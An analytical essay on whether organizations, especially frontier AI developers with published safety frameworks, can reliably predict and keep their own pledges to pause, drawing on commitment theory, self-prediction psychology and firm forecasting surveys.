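# How well organizations predict their own future conduct under competitive pressure

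## What does it mean for an organization to predict its own conduct?

Organizations often predict what they themselves will do. A central bank indicates where it expects to set interest rates, a government gives the opening date of a railway, and a manufacturer tells customers how long it will supply spare parts. Unlike a weather forecaster, an organization making such a self-prediction has some control over whether it comes true, and usually also wants people to believe it.

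Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have made an unusual prediction about their own conduct by writing down the conditions under which they would stop building or releasing their own product. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

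### Safety frameworks and the people who rely on them

The statements about stopping mostly appear in safety frameworks, which are frontier developers' published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. When a model reaches that level, the developer is supposed to have protections against misuse and theft of the model, or else stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

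Microsoft, as METR quotes it, writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. Meta writes that it will stop developing a model if it cannot reduce the model's critical risk. Though the wording varies, both companies say they will pause if their safeguards are not ready.

Governments have relied on companies' predictions of their own conduct. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and the UK government said in a press release that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all." People act on such a promise before the company has to keep it. A regulator who believes it may see less need to legislate. An engineer may take a job because of it, and can't get those years back if it proves false. An investor may see it more as a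 warning, since a company that would pause might one day have nothing new to sell.

### One sentence, four readings

What would make "we will pause if our safeguards are not ready" wrong depends on what kind of statement it is.

Taken as a forecast, a company's statement that it will pause if its safeguards are not ready is wrong if the company carries on without them. If the safeguards are always ready in time, the forecast is never tested. A forecast also carries a degree of confidence, even when the speaker doesn't state it. If a company privately puts the chance of pausing at 80 percent, one failure to pause does not show that its confidence was misplaced. Showing that would require a run of similar forecasts, of which far fewer than 80 percent came true. A forecaster is not at fault merely for being wrong, but it may be at fault for carelessness, for instance if it never looked at what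 similar companies did under similar pressure.

The sentence could instead report what the company now intends to do. It is then false only if the company has no such plan on the day of publication. A change of plan a year later would not make it false, so the statement can be faulted only for insincerity. It is not obvious where to look for a company's intention, but the nearest equivalents are probably a decision by someone with the authority to make it, and preparations that make sense only if the company plans to pause, such as a budget for the idle months. A company that has never worked out what a pause would cost probably does not intend to pause.

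A pledge gives other people a claim on whoever makes it. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, gives the example of someone who has promised to pick up a friend and so can no longer spend the afternoon reading, even after deciding that reading would be a better use of it. Likewise, a company that breaks a pledge is open to blame even if it forecast carefully and made the pledge sincerely. But no outsider can enforce a pledge in this field, and it is backed mainly by the company's reputation. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a party can stake its reputation only if people can see both its original position and the final outcome. Publishing a pledge shows people the original position, but outsiders may never see whether the safeguards were in fact ready.

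Finally, it could be a binding commitment, a claim that some existing arrangement would stop the company from carrying on or penalize it for doing so. On this reading, the sentence would be false the day it appears if no such arrangement exists. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Without that right, a company would have trouble borrowing money, because lenders want to be able to take it to court.

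California has moved the frameworks partway from pledges to binding commitments. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, records that the act requires large frontier developers to implement and publish frameworks and creates civil penalties for violations. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the lowest annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large". Each developer also still writes the framework it must follow.

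The wording of a statement seldom settles whether it is binding or only describes current intentions. The Seoul text, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has the companies "commit" not to build or release a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. It also describes the commitments as voluntary and allows that the companies' approaches "may evolve" so long as they publish their reasons. OpenAI's framework, in METR's excerpts, calls for a halt to development at the highest capability level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It also leaves all final decisions, including whether to accept "any residual risks," to the chief executive or a delegate. An engineer could therefore find support in such documents for the first reading, and a company lawyer for the second.

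### Who is "we"?

Even individuals can find it hard to predict their own conduct. Schelling's lecture on self-command, available from the Tanner Lectures (2024), discusses decisions in which a person's preferences at the moment of choice differ from their earlier ones. His example is someone who puts the alarm clock across the room at bedtime because they don't trust themselves to get up when it rings.

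In an organization, the person who predicts a decision and the person who later makes it may be different people. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) discusses a passage by the political scientist Terry Moe about two problems that parliamentary governments face. A governing party can make a deal with its supporters today and undo it tomorrow. It also cannot bind the next government, which will have the same power to undo the deal. A chief executive who promises a pause three years from now faces both problems, since she may change her mind or leave before then.

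Groups are also hard to predict because a group's choice can change even when no member's opinion does. Suppose a board has three factions of equal size. The first prefers a pause, then a limited release, then a full release. The second prefers a limited release, then a full release, then a pause. The third prefers a full release, then a pause, then a limited release. Two of the three factions prefer a pause to a limited release, two prefer a limited release to a full release, and two prefer a full release to a pause. Each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, so the result can depend on which pair the chair puts to a vote first. Sánchez-Cuenca lists this kind of instability among the reasons politicians look for ways to commit themselves.

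The people who draft a promise often don't decide whether to keep it. According to METR, an internal safety group at OpenAI assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the chief executive decides. If safety staff write "we will pause", they are partly predicting what someone else will do under pressures that fall mostly on that person.

An organization's conduct can sometimes be easier to predict than an individual's, because an organization can give an agent written instructions and make them difficult to change. It is hard for a person to bind himself in this way. Schelling imagines a buyer whose board has authorized him to pay up to $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months. Everyone can predict that he will refuse to pay more.

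### Time inconsistency

An organization's announced plan may fail even if the same honest people stay in charge and never disagree. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why this happens to governments, and its simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But people know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the better choice, so they build, and the government protects them. A plan is called time-inconsistent when, as here, it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

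The argument can be put in two periods. Call the government's policies π₁ and π₂, the public's decisions x₁ and x₂, and the resulting social benefit S, which depends on all four. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. Write X₁ and X₂ for the rules by which the public responds. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ at which

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

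A government that could fix π₂ at the outset would add to the left-hand side the effect of the expected policy on what people do first:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The two choices coincide only if this extra term is zero, which means either that expectations of later policy do not change early behavior or that the change makes no difference to S. (Kydland and Prescott's vocabulary can trip a reader up here. They call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each date given what has already happened, so the better plan is the inconsistent one.)

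In Kydland and Prescott's model, the trouble arises because no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how their decisions affect earlier expectations. They say explicitly that it is "not due to myopia", and nobody in the model is weak either.

A promise to pause can have the same structure. Suppose a company promises to pause if a model is finished before its safeguards are, and this persuades cautious engineers to join and regulators to hold back. The company gets these benefits as soon as people believe the promise. When the time comes to pause, doing so would set the company back, and the only gain left would be to its reputation, which may help it next time. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start, while the rest will rely on a promise the company has reason to break.

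That is only a tendency. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to deny it protection and let everyone copy it, but hardly anyone proposes this. People instead compare whole rules for patents, including how long they should last, and weigh the effect on inventors who have not yet started work.

### Precommitment

If the later choice is the problem, one answer is a precommitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes an option or attaches a penalty to it. Schelling described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and gave the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if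 he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 becomes his actual limit.

Schelling also saw how such devices can fail. The seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Visible loopholes weaken a commitment in advance, and so do vague limits, because everyone can tell that both sides may later prefer to decide that nobody has crossed the line. "Ready", in the sentence about safeguards, is a vague limit unless the company defines it beforehand.

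The standard image of self-binding is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the story. "Ulysses Revisited", the first chapter of his 2000 book on the subject, gives the motives for self-binding as passion, a change in preferences, and time inconsistency. People bind themselves by removing options, penalizing or delaying them, or keeping themselves ignorant of them.

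It is doubtful that the idea of self-binding carries over from a person to a group, and Elster came to doubt it himself. He had once treated constitutions as a nation's way of tying itself to the mast, as Ulysses did. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) reports that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his view: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." He thinks the remark is too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

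Ulysses' crew could keep him tied to the mast because the wax in their ears stopped them from hearing the Sirens' song. The second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza making a similar point about kings who instruct their judges to disregard royal orders that break established law. This protection matters for companies too, but a company whose directors, executives and staff all stand to gain from the next release has no one similarly shielded from temptation. In a magazine essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew are supposed to know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one now shouting to be untied. When a company revises its policy, its employees must likewise decide whether to trust the original policy or the revision, without being told which one was shaped by temptation.

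Sánchez-Cuenca argues that commitments that consist of rules are never fully credible, because people can always override a rule. Germany's constitution protects certain articles from amendment, but the article that protects them can itself be amended. Whatever makes a commitment hard to escape also tends to make it hard to adopt. In 1985, the United States Congress passed a law meant to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic cuts. Congress exempted some crucial programs and kept the power to change the schedule of cuts. It used that power in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

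Binding oneself is not always wise. A device that blocks a bad change of mind will also block a good one, and Schelling called binding oneself a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side cannot see and understand the commitment.

### Three ways for a statement to fail

Suppose a company says it will pause if its safeguards are not ready, and then carries on anyway when they aren't. Outsiders see only that it carried on, which could have come about in quite different ways.

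The company may never have intended to pause, in which case its statement of intention was false from the start. The evidence would be what executives told each other at the time and whether anyone prepared for a pause.

Alternatively, the organization may have meant what it said but misjudged what it would later choose. Its leaders expected to accept the sacrifice, but when the time came, they did not. In that case the statement was an inaccurate forecast, and the useful evidence is how well people and organizations usually predict their own behavior.

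A company may also break a promise because circumstances changed and breaking it seemed right, even to people who had made it sincerely and had reasonably expected to keep it. A safeguard that looked essential may turn out to be useless, or a pause may do more harm than anyone expected. Whether that excuses the company depends on how far it could have foreseen the change, and on whether it had written an escape clause, which releases the promiser in stated circumstances. Arguments over Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause are partly about which of these explanations is correct.

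When a company breaks a promise, its own explanation does not establish whether it meant the promise. Schelling observed that anyone who backs down from a commitment needs an excuse, ideally a reinterpretation of the original commitment that even the other side finds persuasive. A company that never meant its promise and one that lost its nerve therefore both have good reason to say that circumstances changed.

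Time inconsistency makes broken promises even harder to classify. In the flood plain example, nothing unexpected happens, yet once the houses are built, the better choice is to build the levees. A company in that position can truthfully say that keeping its promise no longer makes sense, but the change was predictable when it made the promise. The failure counts as insincerity if its leaders foresaw the change and promised anyway, and as misjudgment if they did not foresee it.

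## How well do people predict what they will do?

A company that promised in good faith to pause, and then carried on, may have wrongly predicted what it would do. Individuals often make the same mistake. Psychologists have measured it by asking people how likely they are to do something and later checking whether they did.

### Shoppers, householders and blood donors

Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, approached shoppers who were leaving a large hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project. They asked each shopper for the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, of finishing the project within 30 days. A month later they reached 130 of them. These shoppers' average estimate had been 92 percent, but 75 percent said they had finished. Of the 87 who had answered "100 percent", 13 had not finished.

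For a second study, the researchers telephoned residents of Waterloo Region in Ontario and asked them to name something they hoped to do within three months but had not yet started. Some named a household project and others a leisure activity, such as a weekend away. On average, they gave themselves a 67 percent chance of finishing, but only 31 percent did. Forecasts were almost the same for leisure activities as for household projects. Respondents aged 40 and older overestimated their chances by 38 percentage points, and younger ones by 33.

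Poon and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that people forget to consider what might get in the way. Some participants rated possible obstacles and competing demands on their time before making a forecast, while others made the forecast first. Thinking about obstacles first made no reliable difference. Shoppers who did so forecast 89 percent on average, against 92 percent for the rest. In the telephone study, forecasts were slightly higher after people had thought about obstacles (69 percent against 64).

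People apparently allowed about enough for the obstacles they could name, rather than playing them down. On a ten-point scale, the telephone respondents expected obstacles to matter 5.8 and later rated them 6.0, a difference small enough to be chance. A statistical model that gave the obstacle ratings whatever weight best fitted the results was also no better than people's own forecasts at predicting who would finish.

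That left a third hypothesis, that people give too much weight to how strongly they intend to act when they make the forecast. In the telephone study, people with stronger intentions were more likely to finish, but their forecasts rose more than their completion rates, so the most determined people overestimated the most. The evidence from the hardware store is weaker because nearly 80 percent of the shoppers gave their intention the top rating. Those shoppers forecast 97 percent, and 79 percent finished, while the others forecast 73 percent, and 63 percent finished.

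A last study asked students about donating blood. Some first went through a list of things that could stop them, such as a busy week or a fear of needles, and things that could help, such as a reminder. They were more willing than other students to agree that something might stop them, but their forecasts were no lower and followed their intentions just as closely. Poon and colleagues conclude that people asked for a probability look mainly at the strength of their intention and don't adjust enough for how loosely actions follow intentions. The list could only include obstacles that someone had thought of, and much of what stops people is probably unforeseen.

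Earlier experiments by Koehler and Poon (2006), which Poon and colleagues summarize, separately varied the strength of people's intentions and whether they received a reminder. Participants estimated how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research project. Telling some of them that their help was crucial, rather than merely useful, strengthened their intentions and raised their forecasts but had little effect on participation. A reminder just before the survey began raised participation substantially but barely affected the forecasts. Koehler and Poon also asked students about a campus blood clinic two weeks away. Only 20 percent gave blood, and again the forecasts rose more steeply with intention than the donations did.

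People who underestimate how much reminders would help them have little reason to arrange any. Koehler, White and John studied this in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010), in part by offering people a service that gave savings tips and monitored their spending. Participants expected the service to make other people 17 percent more likely to keep to a budget, but to make almost no difference to their own chances. The actual improvement was about 11 percent. Similarly, a chief executive who feels strongly about pausing could see little need to prepare for a pause.

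### How far intentions carry

People's intentions predict their behavior imperfectly, so relying on them can do harm. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they later do, across 422 studies. Intentions therefore account for about 28 percent of the variation in behavior (0.53 squared). A newer review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), reports a correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies.

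These figures also show what it means to give an intention too much weight. Express intention and behavior as standard deviations above or below their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. The best straight-line forecast is then

forecast behavior = r × intention.

Because the correlation between intention and behavior is 0.53, an intention one standard deviation above average justifies a forecast only about half a standard deviation above average. Someone who turns a strong intention into an equally strong forecast is acting as if the correlation were 1.

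A correlation also can't show that intentions caused the behavior, since people who already jog both intend to jog and do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. The second figure probably overstates the effect of intentions because, as Conner and Norman point out, behavior still changed by 0.20 in 15 other experiments that barely changed intentions. Later reviews of diet and exercise also found that behavior changed less than intentions, though the size of the difference varied.

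Most of the gap between intention and behavior comes from people who intend to act and then don't, rather than from people who act without intending to. If companies are similar, a company that declines to promise a pause probably won't pause, but a promise to pause is a less reliable sign of what a company will do.

According to Sheeran and Webb, the best sign that people will follow through on an intention is that they report the same intention when researchers ask again later. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones. Intentions that come from social pressure also predict behavior less well than those that come from a person's own beliefs about the action, which is a reason for some caution about promises that companies make at a government's urging.

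### The planning fallacy

The best-known error in self-prediction is underestimating how long a project will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go as planned even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their final semester when they would hand in their honors theses. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

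Buehler and colleagues tested whether students made optimistic predictions only because they thought these sounded good. They asked about everyday tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs, and told some students that the purpose was to test the accuracy of their predictions. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. The students also seem to have believed their predictions. On average, they were 74 percent sure of finishing their academic work on time, but they finished 37 percent of it by the time they had predicted.

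In another study, participants thought aloud while making a forecast. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about possible problems, and 1 percent were about past problems. When asked, they remembered past delays but tended to blame them on temporary causes specific to those tasks, which lets a person admit having been late before and still expect to finish on time.

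The forecasts were too early, but students who predicted a later date for their thesis tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. The forecasts were therefore a reasonable guide to which students would finish first.

### Errors about tasks and errors about choices

People can mispredict what they will do by misjudging a task, as when a builder allows a month for foundations that take three, or by misjudging a choice, as when someone plans to start a diet on Monday but decides against it that day. Experiments on the planning fallacy mix the two errors, although the term suggests only the first. In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008) distinguish underestimating how long the work takes from spreading the effort badly, for example by leaving most of it to the end.

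One of Buehler and colleagues' studies shows how much a late start can matter. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those the researchers did not prompt to think about the past expected to finish after 5.5 days and finished after 6.8. An hour's work can't easily run a day over, so most of them must have started later than they expected.

An experiment in *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2016) comes closer to isolating the choice. Over four weeks, participants at a Harvard laboratory chose how many rounds of a tedious task, identifying characters on a screen, they would do at various wages, both that day and on later dates. They chose about 3.3 fewer rounds when the work was immediate than when they chose ahead of time. Economists call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate effort and rewards. When asked to predict their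 own later choices, participants showed almost no awareness that they would change their minds. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, by contrast, knows all along that it will build the levees.

Developers' statements about safeguards involve both kinds of forecast. "Our safeguards will be ready by the time the model needs them" is about a task, and "we will pause if they aren't" is about a choice. The two errors can compound, because a company that underestimates how long its safeguards will take is more likely to finish a model without adequate protection and then have to choose whether to pause.

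### Why other people are easier to predict

Fedyk's participants predicted each other's behavior more accurately than their own. They expected other people to choose about 1.4 fewer rounds when the work was immediate, which is less than half the actual drop, but they expected no drop in their own choices.

The same difference appears in studies of good deeds. Most people think they are more generous than their peers, which could mean that they are too cynical about others or too kind to themselves. Across four studies, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, found that people were mostly too kind to themselves. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures from this and related work:

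| Action | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up spilled puzzle pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

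The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, is probably the closest of these to a company's situation, although the players had little at stake.

The puzzle-piece study helps explain the pattern. Although people overestimated how likely others were to help by more than twenty points in both conditions, they knew that bystanders make others less likely to help and judged the size of that effect fairly well. But they thought bystanders would not affect their own behavior. Epley and Dunning attribute part of the difference to base rates, meaning how often people in general do the thing in question. Their participants readily used base rates to predict others' behavior but were unwilling to apply them to themselves.

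People do not always know better than outsiders whether they are more or less likely than average to act. In one voting study that Dunning describes, strangers who knew five facts about a person's attitude to the election predicted that person's voting about as well as the person did, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.51. Roommates and parents predicted how long students' romances would last better than the students did.

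Fedyk found the same pattern with a deadline. At the start of a course in San Francisco, 57 students learned that they would have to choose a company to analyze and email their choice to the instructor by April 2. On average, they predicted that they would send it 22 days early and that their classmates would send it 9 days early. They actually sent it an average of 7 days early, and about a quarter of them missed the deadline.

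Outsiders do not always predict better, though, because a base rate helps only if the new case resembles the old ones. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when students would finish the hour-long computer exercise. On average, the observers guessed 1.7 days too late, while the students had guessed 1.3 days too early, and the observers were no more accurate overall. The observers paid more attention to the students' habit of finishing just before a deadline, but this time the students finished earlier than usual.

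### What carries over to organizations

There is no obvious reason why conviction should mislead the leaders who draft a promise less than it misled the shoppers. But it would be wrong to apply the percentages to them directly, because the gap ranged from 17 points in the hardware store to 36 in the telephone study, and it may depend on culture. Dunning reports that at a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer candies than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

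People often fail to do what they intended because they forget or miss an opportunity. These causes should matter less in a company, which can schedule a promised safety test, assign someone to run it and require a signature before a release. But a company can also lose the people who cared about the promise.

Forecasting as a group does not remove the bias. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. Those estimates were group judgments, which the researchers note are often more extreme than individual ones. The study does not show that discussion made the engineers more optimistic, because that would require comparing their joint forecast with what each would have predicted alone.

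Companies also have motives that the students lacked. The students gained little by naming an early date, but Buehler and colleagues observe that people seeking approval for a large construction project may deliberately understate its cost and duration. A developer's promise to pause may likewise combine honest overconfidence with deliberate exaggeration, and the experiments mainly measure overconfidence.

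Stating a prediction or an intention can make people more or less likely to follow through. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, reviewed studies in which asking people whether they would do something often made them more likely to do it. Sheeran and Webb, however, describe research on intentions that express who someone wants to be. People became less likely to carry out such an intention when others took notice of it, apparently because the recognition already felt like success. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger in a company that publishes a safety policy and wins praise for it.

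Deadlines set by other people had a much clearer effect. Of the students who described academic work with a deadline to Buehler and colleagues, 81 percent met the deadline, but only 39 percent finished by the time they had forecast. In the computer exercise, the researchers randomly assigned students a deadline of one or two weeks. Students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and students with two weeks finished after 9.1 days. Because the assignment was random, this difference shows that the deadlines affected when students finished. Reminding students of their past record and making them relate it to the exercise removed the optimism from their forecasts but did not make them finish sooner.

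## How often do organizations do what they said they would do?

The shoppers and students in these experiments mostly predicted their own conduct by themselves, with nobody to hold them to a plan. Firms might do better, because they have budgets and accountants and forecast the same things every year. Economists can check this using surveys in which research institutes and central banks regularly ask firms what they plan to do and later ask what they did. The firms answer in confidence and can change their minds without wronging anyone. Their plans are therefore simpler to study than public pledges, because they gain nothing by exaggerating.

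### Spending plans

*Surprise, Surprise* (Bachmann, Elstner and Hristov, 2014) studies four decades of investment plans by West German manufacturing and mining firms. Every spring and autumn, the ifo Institute in Munich asks these firms how much they will spend on equipment and buildings, and how much they spent the year before. About 3,000 firms answered in the early 1970s and about 1,500 by 2010. On average, they accounted for roughly 40 percent of investment in their industries.

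Investment suits the question well because a firm decides for itself what to spend. For each firm and year, Bachmann and colleagues computed

error = ln(actual spending) − ln(planned spending),

which is negative when the firm spent less than it had planned. For plans made the autumn before, the average error across 47,224 observations was 0.035 and the median was 0.008. Firms were about as likely to spend too much as too little.

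Any single plan was still a poor guide to what the firm would do. The average error in either direction was about 55 percent. In a quarter of cases the firm spent at least 30 percent less than it had planned, and in another quarter it spent at least 54 percent more. Firms' forecasts improved as the year went on, but even in the autumn, with about three months left, they misjudged the year's total by an average of 28 percent.

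Careless reporting does not seem to explain errors of this size. Firms reported each year's actual spending twice, and Bachmann and colleagues left out cases in which the two reports differed by 10 percent or more. Including those cases did not change the findings. Timing may explain more, since a machine that arrives in January instead of December moves its whole cost into the next year. The survey can't distinguish a late delivery from a lost customer or a change of mind.

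Different firms' errors largely cancel out over forty years, leaving an average near zero, but in a recession many firms fall short together. In a typical recession year, firms invested 14.6 percent less than they had expected the autumn before. Plans fulfilled in good years are therefore weak evidence of what the same firms will do in a bad year.

### Optimism, overconfidence or noise?

These figures are evidence against widespread optimism, at least about investment, but they don't show whether firms know how uncertain their plans are. Testing that requires both a forecast and a set of probabilities from each manager. Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, had both from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey that draws about 300 responses, mostly from finance chiefs.

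Each manager names five possible figures for the firm's sales growth over the next year, from lowest to highest, and gives each a probability. Call the figures x₁ to x₅ and the probabilities p₁ to p₅. The manager's forecast is then

μ = Σ pₖxₖ,

and the average error that the manager's own probabilities imply is

u = Σ pₖ|xₖ − μ|.

If managers judge the uncertainty of their growth forecasts correctly, their estimate of it should equal, on average, the distance between forecast and actual growth. In answers from October 2014 to May 2019, these estimates averaged 3.5 percentage points, while the actual distance averaged 18.3.

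The same managers were not overly optimistic. They forecast average sales growth of 4.0 percent, and their firms grew by 5.4 percent, a difference that could be chance. A few rare events also don't explain why their errors were larger than they expected. The US economy was calm throughout the period, and managers underestimated the probability of being wrong by 10 to 20 percentage points, which was common in these data. Managers who gave wider ranges did make larger errors, so they had some sense of their own uncertainty. But the ranges were too narrow by about the same amount whether a manager felt sure or unsure.

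Barrero also found that managers gave too much weight to current conditions. For each additional percentage point of sales growth in the quarter when they made a forecast, they overestimated the next year's growth by about 0.2 points more. When sales were shrinking, they tended to be too pessimistic. A company's forecasts may therefore be most inflated when it feels able to make a generous promise.

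Hiring reflects a firm's own decisions more than sales do, because sales also depend on customers. Barrero found that, after controlling for factors such as industry, size and recent growth, firms that planned one extra percentage point of employment growth grew by about one extra point on average. But hiring plans alone explained only about 15 percent of the variation in firms' actual employment growth. In Sheeran and Webb's review, individuals' intentions explained about 28 percent of the variation in their behavior, although the two figures come from very different kinds of data.

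The overconfidence is hard to explain by managers' wish to impress their firms' owners. The answers are confidential, and Barrero found similar overconfidence in public and private companies, and in firms with and without a chief executive who was a major shareholder.

Price plans look much like investment plans. *Firm expectations about production and prices* (Born, Enders and colleagues, 2022) used another ifo survey, which asks German manufacturers every month whether they expect a product's price to rise, fall or stay the same over the next three months. About 80 percent of some 5,000 firms had an average error statistically indistinguishable from zero. The measure is forgiving because a firm that expected a small price rise and made a large one counts as having made no error.

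In almost every month, the firms' answers were more accurate than two mechanical forecasts, one of no change and one that repeated the latest change. But the firms could have done better, because Born and colleagues could explain about 17 percent of the variation in errors about prices and production, mainly with information the firms already had, such as their order backlogs and recent changes in demand. Larger firms tended to make smaller errors, and so did older ones, except in the 2000s.

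Even when firms' errors average near zero over several decades, firms can all be wrong in the same direction at once. The Bank of England's *Output price inflation* reports that in one survey during a period of high inflation, British firms expected their own price growth to fall by about 2.5 percentage points over the coming year, although it was still rising. According to ING's *Bank of England survey raises hope of lower inflation* (2023), firms in the Bank's panel had typically raised prices faster than they had predicted. Firms set their own prices, so they had mispredicted their own decisions, presumably because their costs rose more than they had foreseen.

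Economists disagree about how managers misread news. In Ma, Sraer and Thesmar's *Do Managerial Forecasting Biases Matter?* (2018), managers who erred in one direction tended to err in the same direction again, which suggests that they adjust too slowly. The managers Barrero studied adjusted too much. Born and colleagues describe a finding that firms overreact to news about themselves and underreact to news about the wider economy, which may partly reconcile the two results. Underreaction would be the greater risk for a company whose promise depends on how its whole industry develops.

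Most of the error in firms' plans thus seems to be noise from events that push some firms above plan and others below it. Managers badly underestimate this noise. They show little of the hardware-store shoppers' optimism, perhaps partly because the question was different. A firm can overshoot its budget as easily as undershoot it, while a shopper can't do more than finish a project.

### How noise breaks promises

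A promise usually sets a minimum or a maximum, and then even unbiased noise produces failures. Suppose that every firm in the German investment survey had publicly promised to spend at least as much as it planned to, and that promising had changed nothing about what it did. The firms would have broken about half of these promises. To be reasonably safe, a firm would have had to promise far less than it intended. The distribution of errors that Bachmann and colleagues report makes it possible to work out how much less:

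| Promised minimum, as a share of planned spending | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|
| 154% | 25% |
| 100% | about 50% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 43% | 90% |
| 30% | 95% |

An organization can raise its success rate by setting easier targets, without becoming more reliable. A firm that promises 30 percent of its plan and meets that target 95 percent of the time is no better at predicting its own conduct than one that promises the full plan and fails half the time. A record of kept promises is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the firm would have done anyway.

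Overconfidence makes matters worse. A careful company might leave a margin by promising only what it could still deliver in a poor year. But if its managers resemble those Barrero studied, who expected errors about a fifth as large as the ones they made, the margin will be much too small.

Making a promise might also change what a firm does, which is often the purpose of promising. A company that has promised to invest a certain sum may make the investment even in a year when it would otherwise have cut back. The confidential surveys can't show how often this happens, because nobody was relying on the answers.

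### Central banks' forecasts of their own decisions

When a central bank forecasts its own interest rate a year or two ahead, many people rely on the forecast. It is also an unusually clean test of self-prediction, because the bank's own board will set the rate and the result is public and exact. If the forecast is wrong, either the economy surprised the bank or the board reacted to the economy differently than it had expected to.

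A central bank does not lose customers to rivals by keeping its word, so competition cannot explain its errors in predicting its own conduct. Those errors give some idea of how wrong an organization can be about itself without competitive pressure.

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) made such a prediction during the pandemic. It had cut its main interest rate, the cash rate, as low as it thought it could usefully go, and wanted people to believe the rate would stay there. CEDA's *Australia has a strong hand. Are we playing it well?* reproduces the bank's October 2021 statement, in which the board said it would not raise the rate until actual inflation was "sustainably within the 2 to 3 per cent target range". The board's central scenario was that this condition would not be met before 2024.

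The board raised the rate in May 2022, about twenty months before 2024 began.

The bank made a conditional commitment about inflation, and "not before 2024" was only its forecast of when the condition would be met. The forecast was plainly wrong. Whether the bank broke its commitment is harder to judge, because the word "sustainably" left the board to decide when inflation qualified. Read literally, the condition would also have stopped the board from acting against inflation far above 3 percent, which the board can hardly have intended. Schelling's warning about vague limits applies here, though in this case the vagueness harmed the bank itself.

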